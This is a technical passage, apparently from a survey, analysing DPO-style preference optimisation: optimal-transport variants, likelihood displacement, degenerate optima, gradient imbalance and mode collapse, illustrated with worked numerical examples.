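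The continued push also means that AOT does not converge to DPO's target distribution. In the three-answer example, if the three pairs are equally common and labels follow the true preference rates, the preferred answers are A, B and C in proportions of 0.40, 0.43 and 0.17, and the rejected answers in proportions of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.49. Any policy that scores B highest and C lowest satisfies dominance, and widening the gaps between the three scores always lowers the logistic loss. With a very large batch, AOT therefore has no finite optimum and pushes the policy towards giving only B, although 47.5% of labellers prefer A to B. With β = 1, DPO on the same data gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08.

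The reason is that sorting cancels disagreement. Suppose that ten labellers compare the same two answers and eight choose B over A. The preferred list contains eight copies of B's score and two of A's, and the rejected list contains the reverse. Matching by rank sets two copies of A against each other, and likewise two copies of B. Six differences remain, all in B's favour, and the minority has no effect on the gradient. Averaging over random batches in which each labeller has a 75% chance of choosing B gives these optima:

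| Labels sorted together | β × best score gap | Preference rate it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1.10 | 75% |
| 2 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 4 | 2.96 | 95% |
| 10 | 4.67 | 99% |

Real batches mix different prompts, so the cancellation is less exact. It occurs whenever a preferred answer to one prompt scores about the same as a rejected answer to another.

Batch size is therefore part of the objective. In their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) note that averaging transport costs over small batches does not optimise the transport cost between the full distributions. Melnyk and colleagues prove that the bias in AOT's gradient disappears as the batch grows. In their experiments, win rates on AlpacaEval rose with batch size up to 35 samples per GPU, the most their hardware allowed. They attribute the rise to a better approximation of dominance.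 The cancellation of minority labels could also explain it, because it makes a larger batch act like a smaller β, and a smaller β also raised win rates in their tests. The batch-size experiment covered only AOT, so it does not show how much DPO would have gained from larger batches.

Their comparison of cost functions is harder to interpret. The logistic cost did better than a squared hinge, max(0, β − d)², and a least-squares cost, (β − d)², all at β = 0.01. But β multiplies the log-ratio gap d in the logistic cost, whereas in the other two it is the gap at which the cost reaches zero. A gap of 0.01 is a 1% change in relative probability, so those two costs reach their minimum almost immediately. IPO, which also uses a squared loss, has a target gap of 50 at the same β. Replacing exact sorting with a smooth approximation, whose gradient also reflects changes in rank, shifted the win rate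 by less than a point.

### What AOT's guarantee covers

Melnyk and colleagues prove that, with n training samples, the expected transport cost of the trained policy exceeds that of the best available policy by at most a constant times n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves this bound. This is the usual rate for estimating an average. AOT achieves it because its scores are single numbers, whereas estimates of transport costs between high-dimensional distributions converge much more slowly. The proof assumes that scores are bounded and that the policy's scores change smoothly with its parameters.

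The bound applies to the penalty for violating dominance, not to the quality of the answers. The second part of the result is that if some policy achieves dominance, the violation shrinks to zero under the plain squared hinge, max(0, −d)². But the reference model already achieves dominance, because its log-ratios are all zero. The preferred and rejected scores are therefore identical, so every preferred quantile is at least as high as the rejected one, and the violation is zero before training begins. The logistic and shifted hinge penalties used in practice avoid this trivial solution by rewarding a positive gap.

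AOT's main practical advantage is that the unpaired version does not need two answers to the same prompt. Melnyk and colleagues trained on datasets with one scored answer per prompt, labelling answers above the median score as preferred and the rest as rejected. However, the normalising constant Z(x) no longer cancels, because it differs between prompts. Preference labels within pairs do not show whether a good answer to one prompt should have a higher log-ratio than a bad answer to another. With a common threshold, every answer to a difficult prompt may count as rejected, including the best one the model can write. Training then lowers the probability of these answers without indicating what should replace them.

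The loss also has no term that rewards variety, because it depends only on the answers' scores and not on how much the answers differ from each other.

### Moving probability between tokens

*PLOT* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's output with a target distribution over the whole vocabulary. It adds a transport term, with a weight of 8, to an existing loss such as DPO's. It builds the target by subtracting each token's frequency in all the rejected answers from its frequency in all the preferred ones, adding a constant to every difference so that the smallest becomes zero, and dividing by the total.

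This recipe gives a strange target. The frequency differences sum to zero, so a token with difference d receives

(1/n) × (1 + d/|d_min|),

where n is the vocabulary size and d_min is the most negative difference. Suppose that there are 100,000 tokens and d_min is one percentage point. A token that is equally common in both sets of answers gets a probability of 0.00001, and one that is a percentage point more common in the preferred answers gets 0.00002. The target is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and it is the same for every prompt and every position in an answer. A policy that matched it exactly would write gibberish, so the term can only be useful as an adjustment to the main loss.

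The transport cost also captures little of the tokens' meaning. A language model represents each token by a vector, its embedding, and tokens with related uses tend to have nearby embeddings. But PLOT sets the cost of moving probability between two tokens to the difference between the lengths of their embeddings. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have length 5, so moving probability between them has zero cost, although they point in opposite directions and lie 10 apart. Using lengths places all tokens on a line, which makes the transport problem easy to solve but discards nearly all the information about meaning. Zhu and colleagues found that the extra term made several tuning methods more resistant to attacks designed to elicit harmful answers. Semantic matching is an unlikely explanation, given how the target and the cost work. A control run with an exactly uniform target would show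 whether the preference data contribute anything to the effect.

OTPO uses transport within a single preference pair to decide how much each token counts. The DPO margin is the sum of token log-ratios over the preferred answer minus the same sum over the rejected one, with every token weighted equally. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, take the model's final internal vector for each token, which reflects both the token and its context. They compute the distance between each vector in one answer and each vector in the other, then find a plan for moving weight from the first answer's tokens to the second's that keeps the distance moved small. Each token's log-ratio is multiplied by the total weight the plan moves from or to that token. A penalty keeps the weights near 1, and a final rescaling makes the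 weights in each answer sum to the length of the shorter answer. The resulting margin goes into the usual logistic loss.

Tokens with a close counterpart in the other answer get more weight than tokens without one. In one example, both answers name Paris as the capital of France, but the rejected answer also lists French writers. The rejected answer's token weights range from 0.55 to 1.13, with the lowest on the writers' names. Rescaling the weights also reduces length bias, because a 29-token answer no longer contributes more total weight than a 20-token one.

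Li and colleagues argue that content shared by both answers is more likely to be relevant to the question. This is plausible when the rejected answer merely rambles, but less convincing when the rejection depends on something that only one answer contains. For example, if an otherwise good answer is rejected because it ends with a dangerous instruction, OTPO reduces that instruction's weight because it has no counterpart in the preferred answer. The weighting also breaks DPO's link to the target distribution. An answer's weighted score depends on which answer it is compared with, so it is not a reward in the Bradley-Terry sense. OTPO has nevertheless been used commercially. *Compass-v3* (2025), a report on a language model for the e-commerce company Shopee, describes it as part of the model's training.

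A related method applies transport to the reward model instead of the policy. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) requires the preferred answer's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a margin, which is set by transport across the batch. The margin is larger when the answers are similar and the reward model barely separates them. Adding a margin changes the rewards the model learns. When 75% of labellers prefer the same answer, a fixed margin of 0.5 raises the loss-minimizing reward difference from 1.10 to 1.40, so the fitted rewards overstate how much the labellers agree.

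### Wasserstein balls around the preference data

A Wasserstein distance can also describe uncertainty about the data. A model's users may have different preferences from the labellers, so Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the worst DPO loss over all datasets within a given distance of the real one. The method has two versions, WDPO, which uses the Wasserstein distance, and KLDPO, which uses KL divergence.

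Suppose that 75% of labellers prefer the first answer in a pair, changing a label counts as a distance of 1, and the texts stay fixed. A ball of radius 0.1 then contains every preference rate from 65% to 85%. A policy that favours the first answer has its highest loss at 65%, so the best value of β × margin is log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, compared with 1.10 for DPO. The smaller margin keeps the policy closer to the reference model, in case the true preference rate is below 75%. The target is still π₀ exp(r/β)/Z, but the reward r comes from the worst-case data.

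Searching over all nearby datasets during training is impractical, so WDPO approximates the search with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data, which measures how much small changes to an example would affect the loss. If the label may vary continuously between 0 and 1, the gradient with respect to the label has size β × |margin|, so the penalty discourages large margins, consistent with the example. However, the theorem behind the approximation assumes that the radius of the ball of nearby datasets shrinks like n^(−1/2) as the dataset size n grows, so it covers sampling error better than a lasting difference between two populations.

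Robustness also comes with a weaker statistical guarantee. For a simplified class of policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in WDPO's parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, whereas DPO's shrinks like n^(−1/2). Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for WDPO and four times as much for DPO. They leave open whether a better proof could close the gap.

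In their most direct test, they trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO did best near the training preferences but got worse as the shift grew, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. The evidence for WDPO, the transport version, is weaker. On an instruction-following test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 55% after DPO, 62% after WDPO and 74% after KLDPO. On the other five tasks in that benchmark, WDPO scored within two points of DPO.

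KLDPO gives more weight to examples with a high loss. Dr. DPO, the method Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also uses a KL ball around the preference data but gives these examples less weight. For two pairs with β × margin equal to −2 and 2, and each method's temperature constant set to 1, KLDPO gives the misordered pair (−2) 88% of the weight and Dr. DPO gives it 12%. Dr. DPO's formula gives the reweighting under which the observed labels are most probable, although Wu and colleagues describe their objective as a worst case.

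Wu and colleagues address labels that were reversed by mistake, while Xu and colleagues address preferences that the training data under-represent. If the policy confidently ranks a pair against its label, the label may well be reversed, or the pair may be especially informative about an under-represented preference. The loss does not indicate whether such a label is a mistake or a minority opinion, so the choice between the methods depends on what is known about the labellers.

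### A Wasserstein penalty towards the reference model

An optimal transport distance can also replace the KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model. Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, motivate this with a question about a picture of a small cat. The reference model puts most of its probability on "cat", while one policy answers "kitten" and another answers "table". Both policies have the same Jensen-Shannon divergence from the reference model, because this divergence, like other f-divergences, does not account for the meanings of the words. If "kitten" lies at distance 0.1 from "cat" and "table" at distance 1, moving all the probability from "cat" to "kitten" has a transport cost of 0.1, and moving it to "table" has a transport cost of 1.

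With a distance between meanings, the Wasserstein penalty is therefore small for rewording and large for changes of meaning. No f-divergence can make this distinction. As a result, the Wasserstein penalty does little to preserve different wordings of one idea and more to preserve different ideas. Suppose that the reference model gives "cat" and "kitten" equal probability and the policy keeps only "cat". The reverse KL is then log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.05. If the two words were "cat" and "table", the reverse KL would still be 0.69, but the Wasserstein distance would be 0.5.

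The best policy also has a different form. For a single choice with penalty strength β, the probability that the reference model gives each answer y₀ moves to the answer y that maximizes r(y) − β d(y₀, y). In the three-answer example, suppose A and B are at distance 0.2 and C is at distance 1 from both. At β = 1, moving from C to B adds 1.1 in reward and 1 in penalty, so C's probability moves to B. Moving from A to B adds 0.1 in reward and 0.2 in penalty, so A keeps its probability. The best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and it would be the same for any reward of A between 0.9 and 1.1. The reward therefore can't be recovered from the policy, so the algebra that turns an f-divergence penalty into a pairwise loss has no equivalent here.

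Na and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, and apply the penalty to the next-token distribution at each position. They compute a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance, the Sinkhorn distance, which subtracts 1/λ times the entropy of the transport plan from its transport cost. In the example, smoothing with λ = 10 changes the best policy to 0.42, 0.54, 0.04. An algorithm that alternately rescales the rows and columns of a matrix finds the plan and a number for each token. This number measures how much the distance would grow if the policy gave that token slightly more probability, and it replaces the log-ratio in the penalty on the reward. Na and colleagues also tried estimating the unsmoothed distance with a separate neural network, but this restrained the policy too weakly.

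As a side effect of smoothing, the reference model is no longer exactly the policy with the lowest penalty. Even if all the rewards in the example were equal, the penalty at λ = 10 would be lowest with 12% of A's probability moved to its neighbour B, because a more spread-out plan has higher entropy.

Another advantage of transport, stressed in the survey by Zhu and colleagues, is that it remains informative when two distributions barely overlap and f-divergences become infinite or stop changing. This matters less for language models than for robots, because a language model normally gives every token some probability and a tuned policy starts out identical to its reference model. The survey also warns that results depend on the choice of cost, which here compares single tokens. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings, which means a small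 edit that reverses an answer can have a low cost. Conversely, two paraphrases that begin with different words can have a high cost at the first token.

In dialogue tests with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Na and colleagues got higher win rates with the Sinkhorn penalty than with KL or other f-divergences at several sampling temperatures. The penalties also differ in strength and smoothness, so the higher win rates may not be due to the semantic distances.

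## What goes wrong when these losses are trained on a fixed set of pairs?

The DPO loss depends on a pair's two probabilities only through the margin, so it does not constrain their total. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, and training lowers these to 0.01 and 0.0001. The preferred answer goes from twice as probable as the rejected one to 100 times as probable, so at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. But about 0.02 of probability has moved to answers that nobody judged. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer had risen to 0.0297 and the rejected one had fallen to 0.000297, with almost no probability moving to other answers.

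*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the preferred answers' log-probability while the loss improves. Such a fall can be correct. In the three-answer example, most labellers prefer A to C, but the target at β = 0.1 lowers A's probability from 0.50 to 0.38 because B is better than both A and C. But a pair contains no information about whether the answers that gain probability are better or worse than the two in the pair.

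### How a training step can lower the preferred answer

Both answers share one network, so pushing the rejected answer down can drag the preferred one with it. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the network's parameters. A small step of size η moves the parameters by ηw(g⁺ − g⁻), where w is the pair's weight in the DPO gradient. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities change by

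preferred: ηw(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

rejected: ηw(g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

A small gradient step on one pair increases the margin between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers by about ηw‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², where η is the learning rate, w is the pair's weight in the loss gradient, and g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. This quantity is never negative, but the preferred answer still loses probability whenever g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². For example, if ‖g⁺‖² = 1, ‖g⁻‖² = 4 and g⁺·g⁻ = 1.5, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by about 0.5ηw and the rejected answer's by about 2.5ηw, so the margin grows even though both answers become less likely.

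This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be longer. The first condition tends to hold when the two answers are similar. The second is common because the gradient of a token's log-probability is large when the token is improbable and close to zero when its probability is near one.

A toy model with one-word answers shows where the probability can go. A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of a hidden vector, which summarises the text so far, and a vector belonging to the token. Suppose that the preferred answer is "No" and the rejected one is "Never", and that only the hidden vector changes. DPO then moves it in the direction of No's vector minus Never's, which here is (1, 1):

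| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector | (−2, 1) | (−3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Probability with hidden vector (−1, 3) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| With hidden vector (1, 5) | 0.73 | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| With hidden vector (2, 6) | 0.12 | 0.00004 | 0.88 |

"Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, and repeated this with ten different prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" replaced it, which is harmless. The effect therefore does not require long answers or conflicting training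 examples. It also occurred with IPO, and in models that had not first been fine-tuned on the preferred tokens.

### From refusing to complying

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). It has the same form as the condition above:

CHES = h⁺·h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²,

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of each answer. They trained models on separate subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, chosen at five levels of the score. The higher the score, the more the preferred answers' log-probability fell, and on low-scoring pairs it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, did not predict the fall. CHES partly measures length, however, since high-scoring pairs often have a rejected answer that is longer than the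 preferred one.

Their most serious result comes from safety training. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or non-refusal. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model broke ties. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The training had no objective other than refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

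Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Filtering therefore works but discards most of the data. Training on pairs of clearly different answers, written by a variety of models and labelled by people, also avoided the problem.

Displacement does less damage where many answers are acceptable. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that the displaced probability usually goes to reasonable answers. Won and colleagues link displacement to a useful smoothing of the policy. In their experiments, spreading changes over many kinds of answer was associated with better instruction-following, while concentrating them was associated with better answers to knowledge questions. Mathematics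 problems have few correct answers, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made mathematics and reasoning worse.

### Degenerate optima

Training for longer does not necessarily bring the preferred answers back. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each probability separately. Because each pair has only one label, the loss is lowest when the margin between the two answers is infinite. The loss therefore approaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero and the preferred answers keep any positive probability. A policy that gives every preferred answer a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and puts the rest on text outside the dataset, has the same loss as one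 that always gives preferred answers.

They also show how gradient descent can reach such a policy in a model that ignores word order and gives each word a single score. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", and "the cat sat" is preferred to "the dog sat". DPO raises the score of "cat", lowers that of "dog" and leaves the scores of the shared words unchanged. When the scores of "cat" and "dog" reach 3 and −3, the probability of the preferred answer has fallen from 0.016 to 0.002, and "cat cat cat" has a probability of 0.75. The effect should be weaker in language models because they use context. Fisch and colleagues find that the preferred answer degrades fastest when the two answers are similar, so early stopping has to balance limiting this degradation against training long enough on more distinct pairs.

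The loss can also level off while the rejected answer is still more probable than the chosen one. Yang and colleagues describe this as a trap. If the reference model makes the rejected answer e⁴⁰ times as probable, a margin of 30 at β = 0.1 reduces the pair's weight to a tenth of its starting value, but the rejected answer is still 22,000 times as probable. However, a margin of 30 is correct if 95% of labellers prefer the chosen answer, so the gradient may be small only because the policy has reached its target.

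### Is the gradient unbalanced?

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute DPO's weaknesses to unequal gradients for the two answers. The derivative of the loss with respect to the preferred answer's probability, divided by the derivative with respect to the rejected answer's, is −π(y⁻)/π(y⁺). In an example from *AdaDPO* (2026), the preferred answer has probability 0.10 and the rejected answer 0.02, so the gradient is a fifth as large for the preferred answer as for the rejected one.

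This imbalance depends on taking derivatives with respect to probabilities, which training does not adjust directly. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are equal and opposite. Ma and colleagues give each answer an independent score and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax. A DPO step then raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's by the same small amount ε. In the example, the preferred answer's probability rises by 0.092ε and the rejected answer's falls by 0.022ε, a roughly fourfold difference. Under these assumptions, the preferred answer's probability always rises. The imbalance therefore cannot explain displacement, which depends on overlap between gradients that the analysis assumes is absent. *AdaDPO* also treats imbalance and displacement as separate problems.

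The proposed remedy, Balanced-DPO, multiplies the preferred log-ratio by λ and the rejected one by 1 − λ, where λ is above one half when the preferred answer is more probable. On a safety dataset, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's helpfulness score from DPO's −0.69 to 0.78 and lowered its harm score from −1.94 to −4.13. Part of this gain may come from a weaker penalty, because with λ near one half the loss is close to DPO with half the β. A simpler version, which raised the gradient on the preferred answer by up to 30%, gained less, with scores of −0.21 and −2.55. However, it is better evidence that extra weight on preferred answers helps, because it left the rest of the loss unchanged.

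### Do on-policy pairs solve the problem?

On-policy pairs consist of answers written by the model being trained. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that they should help, because pushing down an answer that is already improbable has an unwelcome side effect. A gradient step that lowers one answer's log-probability raises every other answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable answer gains the most. The table shows one such step, of size 1, for four answers with independent scores:

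| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down the fourth | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down the first | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer concentrates probability on the most likely one, so a preferred answer ranked second or third becomes less likely. If the rejected answer was likely to begin with, all the others gain probability. A model's own samples are usually likely answers, so rejecting them should do less harm. When only outside data are available, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* recommends fine-tuning the model to make the rejected answers more likely before DPO starts.

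On-policy sampling does not completely fix the problem, which still occurred in the refusal experiment even though each model had written its own pairs. The model is more likely to produce rejected answers that were sampled from it, but two samples from the same model also tend to be alike, and many of the pairs in that experiment consisted of two refusals.

Drawing fresh samples throughout training does not remove the problem either. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question, then raises the probability of the better-than-average ones and lowers that of the rest. They took a single GRPO step on one mathematics question at a time, using eight answers, and measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed.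 For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, that log-probability fell on a substantial share of questions. The worst cases involved wrong answers that were nearly right, or right answers in the wrong format.

When wrong answers were not penalised, the log-probability of correct answers rose several times as much on many questions. But average benchmark performance was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO, so penalising wrong answers is useful even when it makes correct ones gain less probability. Deng and colleagues got better results by reducing the penalty only on the tokens in wrong answers that did most to lower the probability of correct ones.

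Later work reaches similar conclusions. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) identifies two causes in agents that use search tools, which match the two conditions on the gradients: improbable wrong answers and wrong answers whose internal representations resemble those of correct ones. *ANCORA* (2026) adds that a small group concentrates the downward push on the few wrong answers sampled, instead of spreading it over all wrong answers.

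### Which alternatives escape?

Changing the shape of a margin loss does not help prevent both answers from becoming less likely. The losses for IPO, BPO and f-PO on labelled pairs stay the same if both answers' probabilities fall by the same factor. The AOT loss also stays the same if every answer's probability falls by the same factor, because shifting all the scores equally changes neither their order nor the differences between them.

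Another approach is to change the penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the penalty's function f should have its minimum at a probability ratio of 1 or more, and presents this condition as necessary to prevent displacement. For KL, f(u) = u log u fails the condition because its minimum is at 0.37. But u log u − u + 1 meets it, with a minimum at 1, and defines the same KL divergence and the same DPO loss. The condition is therefore not a property of the loss.

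Their method, SquaredPO, replaces log u in the loss with (log u)/u. In tests on summarising Reddit posts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.01, preferred answers still lost probability, but less than under DPO. After four passes through the data, SquaredPO's summaries beat the reference model's 51.0% of the time, compared with 48.3% for χPO and 34.7% for DPO. After one pass, however, DPO had the highest win rate, 51.8%, so SquaredPO mainly prevented the damage caused by further training. This is probably largely because SquaredPO's penalty is stronger at the same β. Its scaled reward gap reaches 3 when the rejected answer falls to a seventieth of its original probability, whereas DPO's reaches 3 only when the ratio between the two answers' probabilities changes by a factor of e³⁰⁰.

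A more direct remedy is to add −λ log π(y⁺) to the loss, which penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability. In the gradient example, this stops the fall once λ exceeds half the pair's weight w. The idea is as old as DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists two early methods, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that combine a ranking loss with a likelihood term. However, the term rewards imitating any answer that won its comparison, including the better of two bad answers. In the three-answer example, with the three pairs equally common, C is the preferred answer in 17% of labels. The added term therefore pulls C's probability towards 17%, although the target at β = 0.1 gives it almost no probability.

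The term also doesn't control where the rejected answer's probability goes. In the refusal experiment, it kept refusals from falling but raised them less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) finds that a likelihood term held the preferred answers' reward within 0.08 of zero while the rejected answers' reward fell to −14.2. The model still lost ability on tasks outside the training data.

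Fisch and colleagues instead fit the policy to a reward model's scores by minimising

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β × margin)².

When the loss fits the margin to a reward model's score difference, the best margin is finite, which removes the incentive to push the probabilities of rejected answers to zero. A single pair still doesn't determine the answers' overall probabilities. If the reward difference is 1.1 and β = 1, two answers with starting probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 fit perfectly at 0.024 and 0.004, but also at 0.006 and 0.001. However, a reward model can score any number of unlabelled pairs, and comparisons that link enough answers determine the whole policy. This method requires training a reward model and scoring the data once before training the policy.

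They also add a forward KL penalty, which limits displacement directly but preserves the probability of bad answers as well as good ones. In their summarisation tests, the penalty alone did not improve on the methods that used reward scores. Those methods beat DPO and IPO when the training labels did not favour longer summaries but the reward used for evaluation did. On ordinary helpfulness data, the gain was small. A version with several reward models won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

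Normalising over many sampled answers, as EXO and f-PO do, also limits how much the model can shift probability between answers without changing the loss. Halving the probabilities of all K answers in one sample leaves the loss unchanged, but when K is large, the sample will usually also include the answers that gained probability, and the loss penalises those gains if the reward scores don't justify them. This requires K scored answers per prompt, and the sample will still miss an answer that the reference model writes once in a million samples.

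The easiest precaution is to monitor the preferred answers' log-ratio during training. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations and found that a positive log-ratio was a better guide to choosing a checkpoint than the margin or the accuracy on pairs.

### How distribution matching fails

A loss that fits the whole target determines the absolute probabilities, but the target may be wrong. Suppose a reward model scores C at 1.2 instead of 0. At β = 0.1, the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. A policy that matches it perfectly has an average true reward of 0.50, down from 0.83 before training. The error matters less at β = 1, where C gets a probability of 0.23. Fisch and colleagues guard against such errors by optimising for the worst case among several reward models. Too small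 a set of models may not include a good one, but with too large a set, almost any change to the policy scores badly under some model, so the policy barely moves.

The policy may be unable to represent the target distribution, even if the target is correct. Suppose the target gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" half the time each, but the policy must choose its second word independently of its first. Minimising forward KL makes each word match its overall frequency, so half of the answers are "New Angeles" or "Los York". Minimising reverse KL gives only one of the two cities. Real language models condition on earlier words, so this failure is more likely for subtle dependencies across a long answer, such as whether the conclusion is consistent with the first assumption.

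The last difficulty is estimating forward KL from samples of the reference model, weighted by exp(r/β). Suppose one answer in 1,000 is good, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, each good answer has a weight of about 22,000, and good answers make up 96% of the target distribution. But 90% of samples of 100 answers contain no good one, so all the weights are equal and there is nothing to learn from. If a sample contains exactly one, that answer has 99.6% of the total weight, and training amounts to copying it. Sampling from the policy as it improves makes good answers more common, but the first ones still have to turn up by chance.

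## Why do preference-tuned models give less varied answers?

A chat model asked many times to pick at random from a few options tends to keep picking the same one. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), when the prompt called for a uniform choice, more than 94% of calls gave the same option. On some prompts, the options' log-probabilities differed by more than 14, a factor of over a million in probability. The models could still describe the distribution they failed to sample from. This collapse is common but not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds models whose answers vary more than the data they should match.

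Researchers have blamed the direction of the KL divergence, the target distribution, the limits of the model and its optimiser, and the preference labels.

### Is reverse KL to blame?

People usually blame reverse KL for the loss of variety because it has a reputation for favouring a single mode. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, argues that the reverse KL penalty stabilises training but sharpens modes and suppresses varied reasoning. Its method multiplies the reference model by a guide function, which improved accuracy on both single and repeated attempts. But changing the reference model also changes the target distribution, so the improvement does not show that reverse KL caused the problem.

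DPO is a problem for this account. Given enough answers per prompt, DPO fits the policy to its target by minimizing forward KL, which is supposed to make the policy cover all of the target's modes. But DPO-tuned models still lose variety.

Mode-seeking also depends on the policy being too simple to match its target. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues fitted two kinds of distribution to a target with several peaks. A single bell curve showed the textbook difference between the two divergences, but a flexible distribution with a separate probability for every outcome came close to the whole target under either one.

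Forward KL can also lose an old mode. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. Both behaviours are already correct, and only the old one's weight w remains to be learned. If the two never overlap, forward KL on new data alone equals log(1/(1 − w)), which is lowest at w = 0, when the old behaviour has disappeared. Reverse KL towards a target that contains both behaviours keeps both. But the two cases also use different targets, and the paper's formulas show that either divergence recovers the correct weight when the target is the mixture. The result is therefore better evidence about the choice of target than about the direction of the KL.

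The choice of penalty matters in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reverse KL worked better, and the paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. This explanation fits the usual intuition, but the two penalties also have different optima.

### A target that is already narrow

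GX-Chen and colleagues argue that models often lose variety because training succeeds in matching a target distribution that itself has little variety. Under this target, the odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). In the three-answer example at β = 0.01, the reward gap of 0.1 between B and A gives B 99.99% of the probability. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the same gap multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³. A model that reduces any divergence from the target to zero reproduces this distribution, so a better fit cannot restore the variety.

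A forward KL penalty gives a less extreme target, in which an answer's probability is βπ₀/(Λ − r) for a constant Λ above the highest reward. At β = 0.01, the probabilities are 95% for B, 5% for A and 0.2% for C, so most users would still see only B.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The disagreement is about whether "collapse" means a probability of exactly zero. The paper proves that the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does. But at β = 0.01 the probability of C is about 10⁻⁴⁸, too low for C to appear in any number of samples anyone could draw.

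When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the target keeps the reference model's odds between them. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually gives any correct answer a reward of 1 and the rest 0. If one correct solution is 15 times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also 15 times as likely under the target, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse by design. It explains why training does not make rare solutions more common, but it cannot explain a loss of variety among correct answers, because the target preserves the reference model's variety among them.

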